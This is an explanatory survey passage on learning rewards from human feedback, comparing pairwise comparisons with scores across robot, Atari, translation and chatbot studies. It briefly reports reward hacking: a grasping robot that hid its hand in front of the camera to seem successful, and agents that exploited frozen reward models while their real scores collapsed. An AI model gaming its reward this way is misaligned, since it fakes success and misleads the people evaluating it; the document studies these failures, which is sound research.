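The researchers first used tasks that already had a reward function, so they could measure how well the agents did. They hid this function from the agents that learned from comparisons. They compared agents trained on people's answers with agents trained on the true reward and agents trained on the answers of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

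The eight robot tasks included running, swimming and balancing a pole. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their progress was less stable. With 1,400 answers from the program, they did slightly better than those agents. The researchers thought the learned reward might be easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually came before a reward.

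People's answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned considerably more from people. The instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The task's own reward function also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The comparison with the program isn't very precise, because each human result came from one run, while each result from the program's answers was an average of five. Also, one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the tasks.

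The results for the seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a good deal but did not match it. In most games, 5,500 human answers worked as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggested that human answers may have been less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or worked at irregular times, so that too many answers referred to the same stage of training.

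In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. Agents trained on simulated answers eventually played it well, but the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. The researchers thought short clips of the game might be confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a post about the work, also listed Breakout among the games where the system "failed to work at all".

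In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, people's comparisons produced a much better agent than the program's did. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes, so the program had few clips of overtaking to choose. Contractors chose clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and their agent beat even the one trained on the game's own score.

This advantage depended partly on the learning algorithm. Ibarz's group repeated the method with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. They compared their scores with those from 2017:

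| Game | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 answers | DQN, 6,800 answers |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

DQN could learn Enduro from simulated answers alone, which suggests that human guidance had made up for a weakness in the 2017 algorithm. The choice of algorithm made such a difference, even with the same form of feedback, that we can learn very little about comparisons versus scores by setting the 2017 results against Deep TAMER's.

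The researchers then taught behaviours for which they had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot had about 70 hours of simulated experience, and a person spent less than an hour judging it. Members of the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, but it produced a less elegant backflip. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an agent playing Enduro learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

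The backflip is a good example of a goal that is easy to recognise and hard to write down. The researchers supplied the feedback for these behaviours themselves and judged success by watching the result. They didn't test whether scoring the same clips would have worked as well.

Comparisons also depend on what people can see. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to be grasping it. The team added thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth, which people giving scores would also have needed.

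### Were comparisons better than scores?

Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially in the robot tasks and the new behaviours. Their experience of running the project deserves some weight, but they didn't report how often people changed their minds about a pair of clips, or how much their scores varied when they saw the same clip again. Other researchers later made such measurements.

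In experiments by Ibarz's group, people made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. This is close to the 2017 assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would make them pick the wrong clip in about 5% of comparisons. The group had no corresponding figure for scores. Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been deliberate, because people and the game's designers didn't always want the same thing.

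The 2017 researchers ran an experiment called "target" that used scores instead of comparisons. A program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, learning from scores worked much worse than learning from the program's comparisons. On the Atari games, the two methods gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

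The researchers thought the robots did worse with scores because the size of their rewards varied so much. Suppose three clips have true totals of 1, 2 and 100. If the model predicts 90 for the third clip, the squared error is 100. If it swaps the first two, predicting 2 and 1, the squared errors add up to only 2. Training therefore concentrates on the large total, even if a robot that can barely stand needs to learn the difference between 1 and 2. With comparisons, a prediction of 90 is so far above the other two that comparing the third clip with either of them gives a loss of almost zero, while mixing up the first two gives a loss of 1.31. In the Atari experiments, the researchers limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so this problem hardly arose.

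The experiment therefore tests two ways of fitting a reward model to perfect information, not whether people are better at comparing than scoring. The program applied the same standard throughout, so its scores had none of the inconsistency that was supposed to justify avoiding scores. People can't see the program's units, so they wouldn't score one clip 1 and another 100. They would probably use a fixed range, such as 1 to 10, which would reduce the problem of scale but introduce their inconsistency. The researchers could also have rescaled the program's scores or used a measure of error that gives less weight to large numbers.

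Comparisons don't record how much better one clip is than another, which sometimes matters. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 loses to a clip worth 11 in exactly the same way as to one worth 100. The model can learn the difference only from further pairs, such as the 11 against the 100. In Seaquest, this made it hard to learn how much more the agent could earn by bringing rescued divers to the surface than by shooting enemies. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

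### Single frames and longer clips

The researchers also tried comparing single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, again with simulated answers. The agents did much worse and would have needed considerably more comparisons to match the results from clips. A still picture of a robot in mid-air doesn't show whether it is jumping or falling.

Clips were also a good use of people's time. Contractors needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so clips shorter than one or two seconds saved hardly any time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in line with length. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time grew with length.

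*SP3O* (2026) explains this trade-off theoretically. If a person can watch 3,000 steps in total, they can compare 1,500 pairs of single steps or 60 pairs of 25-step clips. Judging a single step depends almost entirely on a guess about what will happen next, and collecting more judgments doesn't correct an error in that guess. Longer clips show more of what actually happens, but the person can compare fewer of them, so chance has a larger effect. The best clip length is somewhere in between.

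*LEMUR* found that, for a fixed budget, the amount of behaviour in each query mattered considerably more than which clips the program chose. Part of the method's success therefore came from having people judge clips, and scores for whole clips might have had the same advantage.

### When people stop judging too early

In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

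An agent that acts at random reaches only some situations. In Pong, it presumably misses the ball often and almost never wins a point, so people's answers show mainly that missing is bad. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that the model may then predict too much reward and lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. People therefore have to keep judging new clips as the agent learns.

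Ibarz and colleagues found that the problem can arise even with answers collected throughout training. For each of nine Atari games, they took the finished reward model from a successful run, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agent that had learned alongside the model, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The reward it earned from the model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed.

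One cause may be that comparisons of clips don't show exactly when something good happened. Suppose a model has learned to give a reward as the agent approaches a key, rather than when it picks the key up. Both happen within the same 1.7-second clip, so the model still predicts people's answers correctly. But an agent trained on the frozen model can collect the reward repeatedly by stepping towards the key and back. If people are still comparing clips, they can judge those clips as worse as soon as the agent starts doing this often. With continuing feedback, Ibarz's group saw temporary drops in performance but no persistent exploitation.

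Human judgement also introduced faults. In Ant and Enduro, contractors had helped by rewarding intermediate steps, but similar attempts backfired in the 2018 experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person giving feedback punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped it in repetitive behaviour. Sophie's trainers had similarly used live rewards to guide the robot, so replacing scores with comparisons doesn't stop people from trying to guide an agent.

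McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a frozen reward model fails, using simulated answers and a two-legged running robot. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but its reward model was less effective for training new agents. Most of the clips then showed good running, so the model had learned little about the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with.

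They also found a benefit of ensembles unrelated to choosing queries. In a small simulated building where the agent had to stay in the inner room, a single network sometimes predicted high rewards for places that rarely appeared in the clips, and new agents went there. Averaging five networks smoothed out these errors, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. Ibarz's group had trained without an ensemble, which may have made their frozen models easier to exploit, although this later test was far simpler than an Atari game.

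A reward model can also stop working if an agent trains on it for too long. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting an existing reward function with feedback. The corrected functions generally worked for new agents. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, a new agent got worse when it trained for much longer than the agents used during the correction, and the researchers recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as those earlier agents.

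## Tests of scores against comparisons

Christiano's group said that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, but published no figures. Other researchers have tested scores against comparisons in settings from children's games to chatbots. Some measured consistency, or whether people give the same judgement again, and some measured how much a program can learn from each minute of a person's time. A few measured the quality of the agent or reward model trained on the feedback, which matters most.

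Comparisons are modestly more consistent than scores, though not in every study. Results conflict on which takes less time. Training on scores has usually worked about as well as training on comparisons.

### Order effects in ratings

In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam (2011) tested whether the order of two experiences affects how people judge them. They had 76 children aged 8 to 10 play 90-second versions of a game on interactive tiles. After each game, the children rated how much fun it was on a ten-point scale with half-point steps. After each pair of games, they chose the one that was more fun. The children played each pair in both orders, so a child with a stable opinion should have favoured the same game both times.

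The children tended to rate the second game in a pair more highly, but their choices showed no significant order effect. When they played a pair in the opposite order, their ratings favoured the other game 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their choices switched 34% of the time. If practice had made the second game more enjoyable, it should have affected the choices just as clearly.

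The child's ratings and choices rarely contradicted each other. The child gave both games the same rating in 35 of 105 pairs. The reported correlation of 0.857 means that the child chose the higher-rated game in 65 of the other 70.

A second study, with 36 adults and a computer game, gave weaker results. The players reported seven feelings, such as fun and frustration, by rating each game from 1 to 5 and by choosing between games. The order of the games significantly affected their ratings for four of the feelings but did not significantly affect their choices for any. With all seven feelings combined, neither method showed a significant order effect, and ratings switched slightly less often than choices (31% of the time compared with 35%). The players always gave their ratings first, while each game was fresh in their memory. In both studies people judged their own feelings and no program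 learned from the judgements, so the results are evidence only about consistency.

### Judging the same hundred clips twice

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, asked 90 workers on Mechanical Turk to judge three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button. Each clip showed one action. Half of the workers called the action good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Each worker judged 100 clips and then the same 100 again, without being told they were repeats. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

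The table compares the workers' agreement with their own earlier answers to the agreement of someone who picks every option at random and equally often:

| Feedback | Agreement with own earlier answer | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| Score from 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| Score from 0 to 10, gap of at most 1 | 58.2% | 26% |
| Score from 0 to 10, gap of at most 2 | 77.7% | 40% |

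Scores look as consistent as labels once a gap of 2 counts as agreement, but that tolerance also makes agreement by chance much more likely than if an exact match were required. Chance agreement is even higher if people use only part of the scale. Someone who picked at random from the five scores from 5 to 9 each time would come within two points of their earlier answer 76% of the time. The labels have a similar problem, since someone who pressed "good" 80% of the time without looking would repeat their answer 68% of the time. So we can't tell from the percentages alone which kind of feedback was more reliable.

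The study is better evidence of drift. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average judgement moved by more than a twentieth of the scale between the two rounds, and for 48 of them it moved upwards. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 workers who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave labels. MacGlashan's dog trainers had changed their standard in response to the dog's behaviour. In this study, the workers judged recorded clips of a robot doing exactly the same things both times, so drift can occur even when the agent doesn't change and the feedback isn't live.

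Yu and colleagues also checked how well the judgements matched the quantities that learning algorithms estimate from them, including an action's value relative to the alternatives (for TAMER) and its advantage (for COACH). They found no significant difference between scores and labels, but with groups of 45 they could have missed a small one.

The researchers then trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and tested it on the real robot. They rescaled the scores with a method called STEADY, which sorts each person's scores into a high group and a low group. It puts each new score in whichever group keeps the two further apart. STEADY treats the high group as praise and the low group as criticism, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group. A 6 can therefore count as criticism from a generous worker and praise from a strict one.

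Returns on this task could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on rescaled scores averaged returns 4.22 higher than agents trained on good/bad labels, and 5.12 higher than agents trained on raw scores. The workers' scores were the same with and without STEADY, so the improvement came entirely from interpreting them differently. However, the researchers tested STEADY on the scores that had motivated its design, and new trainers might behave differently.

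This experiment tested scores against binary labels, not against pairwise comparisons. Unlike a worker who compares two clips, a worker who labels a single clip "good" still needs a private standard for what counts as good, and that standard can drift.

### Repeated scores and repeated comparisons

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested scores against comparisons more directly in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen people scored 800 machine translations from German into English on a scale of 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Each group judged a quarter of its material twice.

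The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Unlike the raw percentages in the button study, alpha accounts for chance agreement.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between people, after adjusting each person's scores | 0.28 | – |

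People repeated their comparisons somewhat more reliably than their scores, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. People agreed with each other almost equally under the two methods. Adjusting the scores for each person's average and spread raised agreement slightly above that for comparisons. Comparisons have no equivalent adjustment, because they don't show whether someone is strict or generous.

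Kreutzer and colleagues had picked pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed as much as possible on an automatic measure of quality, which should have made them well suited to comparison. Participants found comparing slightly easier than scoring, rating the tasks 5.7 and 4.8 respectively on a scale where 10 meant very easy. People who gave scores had trouble weighing different kinds of error, while people who compared had trouble when two translations were similar or equally bad.

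The researchers also fitted reward models to both sets of judgements. Although raters were slightly more consistent with themselves when making comparisons, the model fitted to adjusted scores agreed better with an automatic measure of how far each translation was from a human one. Training the translation system on a score-based reward model gave the best results, improving BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by more than 1 point.

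*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) revisited these results and objected that researchers had promoted learning from comparisons without evaluating how reliable the comparisons were.

### Accuracy and time on seven tasks

Another way to test people's judgements is to ask questions with known answers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Mechanical Turk. Some people gave a number, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. To compare the two groups, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each group got the order wrong. Taglines and search results have no correct order, so for these they counted how often people disagreed with one another.

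| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
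| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People made fewer errors on every task when they compared items than when they scored them. If they compared two items by first scoring each one in their heads, asking for the scores directly should have been at least as accurate. Shah and colleagues concluded that people compare in some other way.

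However, the advantage was largest for circles and distances, where people had to express an impression in an unfamiliar unit. It was only 2 percentage points for taglines and 5 for search results. Judging these is a matter of opinion, which makes it more like judging an agent's behaviour.

The times are for a whole task, not a single answer. If each item appeared in just one pair, the people who compared items gave half as many answers as the people who scored them. In that case, comparing took longer per answer than scoring for taglines, circles and search results, and less time for the other four tasks.

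A lower error rate per pair also doesn't settle which method tells a program more. Suppose one item is truly 1 point better than another, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the scores put the items in the right order with probability:

Φ(1 / 1.41) ≈ 0.76

If a direct comparison has an error with a standard deviation of 1, it is right with probability Φ(1), or 0.84. But ten scores put all 45 pairs of ten items in some order, while five comparisons of the same items order only five pairs. Comparing is worthwhile if it reduces the error enough to make up for ordering fewer pairs.

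The researchers proved that, once there are many judgements, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for both methods as more are added. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each one is for the task. They recommend first measuring that noise on a few items with known answers.

### Rating clips of robots

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ratings and comparisons on simulated robots like those used in 2017. People sorted single clips into a few classes, such as "bad" and "good", and the researchers fitted a reward model to these ratings.

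The method doesn't assume that everyone means the same thing by "good". It adds up the predicted rewards over each clip and rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class contains as many clips as the person put there. If someone calls seven out of ten clips bad, the boundary falls halfway between the seventh- and eighth-lowest totals. With two classes, the formula for the probability of a "good" rating simplifies to:

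P(good) = e^(kR) / (e^(kR) + e^(kB))

Here R is the clip's rescaled total, B is the boundary, and k reflects how reliably the person rates. If k is 10 and the boundary is 0.7, a clip with a total of 0.5 has a 12% chance of a "good" rating, and a clip with a total of 0.9 has an 88% chance.

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the boundary in place of a second clip. Mathematically, calling a clip good is the same as preferring it to an unseen borderline clip. Binary ratings and comparisons therefore differ less than they seem to, and the main difference is whether the person has to imagine the other clip.

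The researchers first had a program supply the feedback. Five or six rating classes worked better than comparisons for a two-legged walking robot. Two or three worked better for a four-legged robot, and adding more made the results worse. One of the researchers then trained a running robot with between two and eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, perhaps because the meanings of eight classes are hard to remember. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the eight participants used different numbers of classes and spread their ratings very unevenly among them.

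The main experiment involved 20 people who had never seen these robots. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips of one or two seconds and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. The ratings had only two classes, so this part of the study provides little evidence about finer scales.

People gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. For the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the clips in a pair often looked alike. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so ratings could provide up to 14.0 bits a minute and comparisons up to 8.7. People got through more clips when comparing, about 17.4 a minute, but gave only one answer for every two.

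The total times in the 2014 study suggest the opposite. One likely reason is that pressing one of two buttons is quicker than estimating a number. Another is that two videos take longer to watch than one, whereas people can take in two circles at a glance.

White and colleagues found that agents trained on ratings did as well as or better than agents trained on comparisons. Seven people trained the running robot and seven trained a swimming one. For the running robot, the two methods had similar averages, although one person's ratings produced a very poor agent. The researchers also showed averages for the three most successful people, and ratings did better there, but results from people chosen for their success are weak evidence about a typical trainer. The remaining six people taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Both methods worked, and the researchers thought the best backflip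 learned from ratings looked better.

In questionnaires, participants described comparing as more demanding and frustrating than rating, and felt they had done better when rating. Yet they liked the two methods equally. One person preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

Ratings may become less informative later in training. Once most of an agent's behaviour is good, nearly every clip gets the same rating, so the model doesn't learn which good clips are best. The researchers suggested using ratings for quick early progress and comparisons for refinement.

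It may also be possible to speed up comparisons. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested an interface for comparing groups of behaviours instead of one pair at a time. The interface could collect more preferences in the same time, and ten expert users rated it more efficient and more useful than the standard pairwise one.

### What a comparison discards

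Choosing one of two clips doesn't show how much better it is, or whether either is any good. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues tried to recover the strength of the preference with a slider. The person sees two robot movements and drags the slider towards the better one. The middle means no preference, and the ends, −1 and 1, mean a strong preference.

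The program assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in reward, up to the point where the person pushes it all the way. Suppose someone does that whenever the difference is 5 or more:

| Difference in reward | Plain choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.2 |
| 4 | First | 0.8 |
| 7 | First | 1 |

A plain choice shows only that the first movement has the higher reward. A slider position of 0.2 also shows that the difference is about a fifth of what this person considers large, which rules out many more reward functions. But the program has to estimate what each person considers large, so a slider brings back some of the calibration problem of scores, although its middle still has a clear meaning.

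In driving simulations where programs answered the questions, the learner learned more from 20 slider answers than from 20 answers limited to a choice or a tie. When the questions were well chosen, behaviour learned from slider answers earned 100% of the best possible reward, compared with 97% for behaviour learned from choices.

The researchers then asked people to teach a robot how they would like it to serve a drink. Eighteen people took part in one experiment and 14 in another, and they answered ten questions with each method. Models trained on slider answers were significantly better at predicting each person's answers to ten new questions. People also answered the new questions with a slider, which may have favoured the models trained on slider answers.

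When the robot showed people the movement it had learned, however, they were about equally satisfied with either method. With random questions, the choice-trained movement got slightly higher marks, and with selected questions the slider-trained one did, but neither difference was significant. People also found choosing slightly easier and didn't think the slider let them express more. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since plain choices had already led to nearly perfect behaviour in Wilde and colleagues' simulations.

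### Scoring and comparing the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on scores with reward models trained on comparisons, using the same chatbot answers for both. Labellers saw a question with two answers. They scored each answer on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness, then picked the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as too poor to compare.

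The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated strongly (0.90) with the strength of labellers' preference between them. But labellers consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so comparisons picked up differences too small for a five-point scale.

The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers that measures how often a model gives the better answer the higher reward:

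| Training data | RewardBench result |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without their strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues weighted each comparison by multiplying its loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" answer counted as much as three "slightly better" answers. This closed most of the gap between comparisons and scores. They concluded that the form of the judgement matters less than whether training uses everything the labellers expressed. Using both forms gave the best result, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

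The score-based model's rewards were also easier to interpret. They usually fell between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The rewards from the best comparison-based model ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 and made sense only relative to the rewards for other answers to the same question. Because these rewards have no zero point, no one can use such a model to discard every answer below a fixed standard.

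The test was closely matched, but the two kinds of judgement weren't independent. Labellers saw both answers while scoring them, so the scores may already have been partly comparative. They may also have chosen between the answers to match the scores they had just given. In their main chatbot experiments, the researchers trained some chatbots directly on the comparisons and others with the best reward model, which had learned from both scores and comparisons. None of these chatbots learned from scores alone, so the results don't show whether scores or comparisons train a better chatbot.

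Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores and comparisons separately. Thirteen people scored single answers from 1 to 7, and 13 people compared the same answers in 500 pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item and checked whether the scores implied the same result as the comparison.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Scores and comparison agreed | 40.6% |
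| Scores tied, but the comparison favoured one answer | 27.5% |
| Comparison tied, but the scores favoured one answer | 17.5% |
| Scores and comparison favoured different answers | 14.2% |

The scores and comparisons disagreed on almost 60% of the pairs, mostly because of ties. Agreement was still poor, since unrelated scores and comparisons would have agreed on about 33% of the pairs. When neither showed a tie, different answers were ranked higher about a third of the time.

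Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so this conflict doesn't show that individuals contradict themselves. Some of it must reflect disagreement between people, which is common even when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two answers shown together, and these conflicted with the separate scores for 58% of pairs. Since both sets of judgements were scores, the difference between scoring and comparing can't explain that conflict. Seeing the other answer may have changed what people paid attention to, or the judgements may have been noisy.

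The researchers then trained reward models on scores and comparisons from another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, because human feedback would have cost too much. For each new question, a chatbot wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. People compared the selected answers with those of a stronger chatbot.

When people compared the answers, the chatbot won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the score-trained model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people scored the answers, the two reward models raised the win rate by similar amounts, 5.0 percentage points for the score-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. The apparent advantage of training on comparisons therefore depended on testing with comparisons too. There were also more comparisons to train on (46,500) than scores (24,600). RewardBench also tests models on pairs, but the score-trained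 model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* did slightly better on it than either model trained only on comparisons.

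## GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE: live scores converted into comparisons

In most tests of scores against comparisons, people gave the two kinds of feedback separately, so chance differences between people or sessions could affect the result. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen avoided this problem by converting live scores into comparisons and training new reward models on them. The scores came from 50 people who had rated game-playing agents in an earlier experiment, GUIDE. For the 15 trainers who had done best on cognitive tests, the conversion led to better agents in all three games. Across all 50 trainers, it led to slightly worse agents in one game, unless the researchers also combined the trainers' models.

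### A score every half second

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward and punishment keys of earlier live methods with a continuous scale from −1 to 1. The trainer holds the mouse cursor over the scale while watching the agent, and the program reads the cursor's position about twice a second. Trainers can't stop giving scores as Cobot's users did, but one who stops paying attention presumably leaves the cursor in place and keeps sending the same score.

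People trained agents to play three games:

- In **Bowling**, the agent chooses where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction. Its reward is the number of pins it hits.
- In **Find Treasure**, the agent searches a maze that it can see only where it has already been. It gets 10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every other step, and an attempt lasts at most 15 seconds.
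- In **Hide-and-Seek**, the agent chases another player through a maze for the same rewards. The other player follows a fixed set of rules.

GUIDE adds the trainer's score to the game's own reward. If the trainer gives a step in the maze a score of 0.65, its total reward is:

0.65 − 1 = −0.35

Even the highest possible score only cancels the penalty, so an agent can't gain by going round in circles to collect praise, as TAMER agents that looked ahead could. This probably helps explain why GUIDE could use a discount factor of 0.99.

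To allow for reaction time, the program assigns each score to what the agent was doing 2 seconds earlier in Bowling and 1 second earlier in the mazes. The researchers chose these delays after trying the games themselves.

During the session, a neural network learns by regression to predict the trainer's scores, as TAMER's model did. When the trainer leaves, the network supplies the scores and the agent keeps learning. Zhang and colleagues describe 10 minutes of human feedback per game, though the recordings Ji and Chen used had only 5 minutes for Bowling.

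### What the live scores achieved

The 50 trainers were adults who knew nothing about the games or the algorithm. GUIDE compared their agents with agents that used the same algorithm, DDPG, but learned from the game's reward alone. In Bowling, the two did about equally well. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher, and it needed half the training time to match ordinary reinforcement learning.

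GUIDE also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 50% in the mazes. But Deep TAMER learned only from the trainer, while GUIDE also had the game's reward, so this result is weak evidence that scoring on a continuous scale is better than pressing keys.

Before the training sessions, everyone took six short tests of skills such as reacting quickly and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The researchers picked these 15 by their test scores, not by how well their agents played, so the result doesn't simply come from selecting lucky sessions. The paper gives the correlation between test scores and results as 7.522, which must be a misprint because a correlation can't exceed 1, so it is unclear how closely the two were related.

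Zhang and colleagues evaluated the network that replaced the trainer mainly by looking at examples of its predictions. Ji and Chen, who had both worked on GUIDE, concentrated on the stage when this network takes over.

### How a rising standard misleads regression

Ji and Chen suspected that trainers praise an agent for trying things early on and later expect it to reach the goal. MacGlashan's dog trainers had changed their standard in a similar way. In Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), Chen said that people can coach an agent that plays better than they do because they can judge whether someone is getting better at a task they can't master themselves. But a trainer who scores improvement will give the same behaviour a lower score once the agent has improved.

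Suppose an agent in Find Treasure starts by circling near its starting point, soon begins to wander through the maze, and finally learns to search unexplored areas. The trainer always thinks that searching is better than wandering and that wandering is better than circling. But the trainer's standard rises during the session, so that any given behaviour scores 0.9 less at the end than at the beginning:

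| Behaviour | Early score | Late score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling | 0.2 | Not seen | 0.2 |
| Wandering | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Searching | Not seen | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the agent wanders equally often early and late, regression predicts the averages in the last column. These averages rank the three behaviours in exactly the wrong order. An agent that trains on these predictions after the trainer leaves will learn to circle again.

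### From scores to pairs

Ji and Chen assumed that a trainer's standard hardly changes within five seconds. Their program takes a window of ten consecutive scores, which covers five seconds, and compares every score with every other:

10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs

The behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the program records a tie, because such a small mouse movement may mean nothing. The program then moves the window forward by one score and repeats the process.

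Ten minutes of feedback contains about 1,200 scores and therefore 1,191 windows, which give 53,595 pairs. Most of these are repeats, since a pair of scores half a second apart falls into nine different windows. Only 10,755 pairs are distinct, and all come from the same 1,200 scores, so the conversion gives the reward model many more training examples without adding to what the trainer expressed.

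The program fits the reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in 2017. In the example, pairs from early windows rank wandering above circling, and pairs from late windows rank searching above wandering. The change in the trainer's standard cancels out because it affects both scores in a window equally.

Suppose the trainer's hand is unsteady, so that the better behaviour has the higher score in only three quarters of the pairs. The formula then puts the two behaviours in each pair log 3, or about 1.1, apart. The gap between searching and circling is the sum of these gaps:

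1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2

This corresponds to a 90% chance that the trainer would prefer searching to circling, although no window contained both.

### What the windows can't recover

The calculation works only because the agent wandered both early and late. Without that link, no amount of data could have shown whether searching was better than circling, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains for rankings in general. A neural network would still predict a reward for each behaviour, but the ranking would depend on how the network generalised from other images.

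A long chain of links also makes the result less certain. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat a set of comparisons as an electrical network in which each comparison conducts current between two items. Part of the error in the estimated gap between two items grows with the square root of the electrical resistance between them, and resistances in a chain add up. If only a chain of 16 equally strong links connects early and late behaviour, this part of the error is about four times as large as for a single link. Several separate chains would reduce it.

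Windows also don't help if trainers change their minds about which behaviour is better, because early and late comparisons would contradict each other. The conversion also discards the general level of the scores. If a trainer holds the cursor at −0.9 for five seconds, the program records 45 ties, just as it would for five seconds at 0.9.

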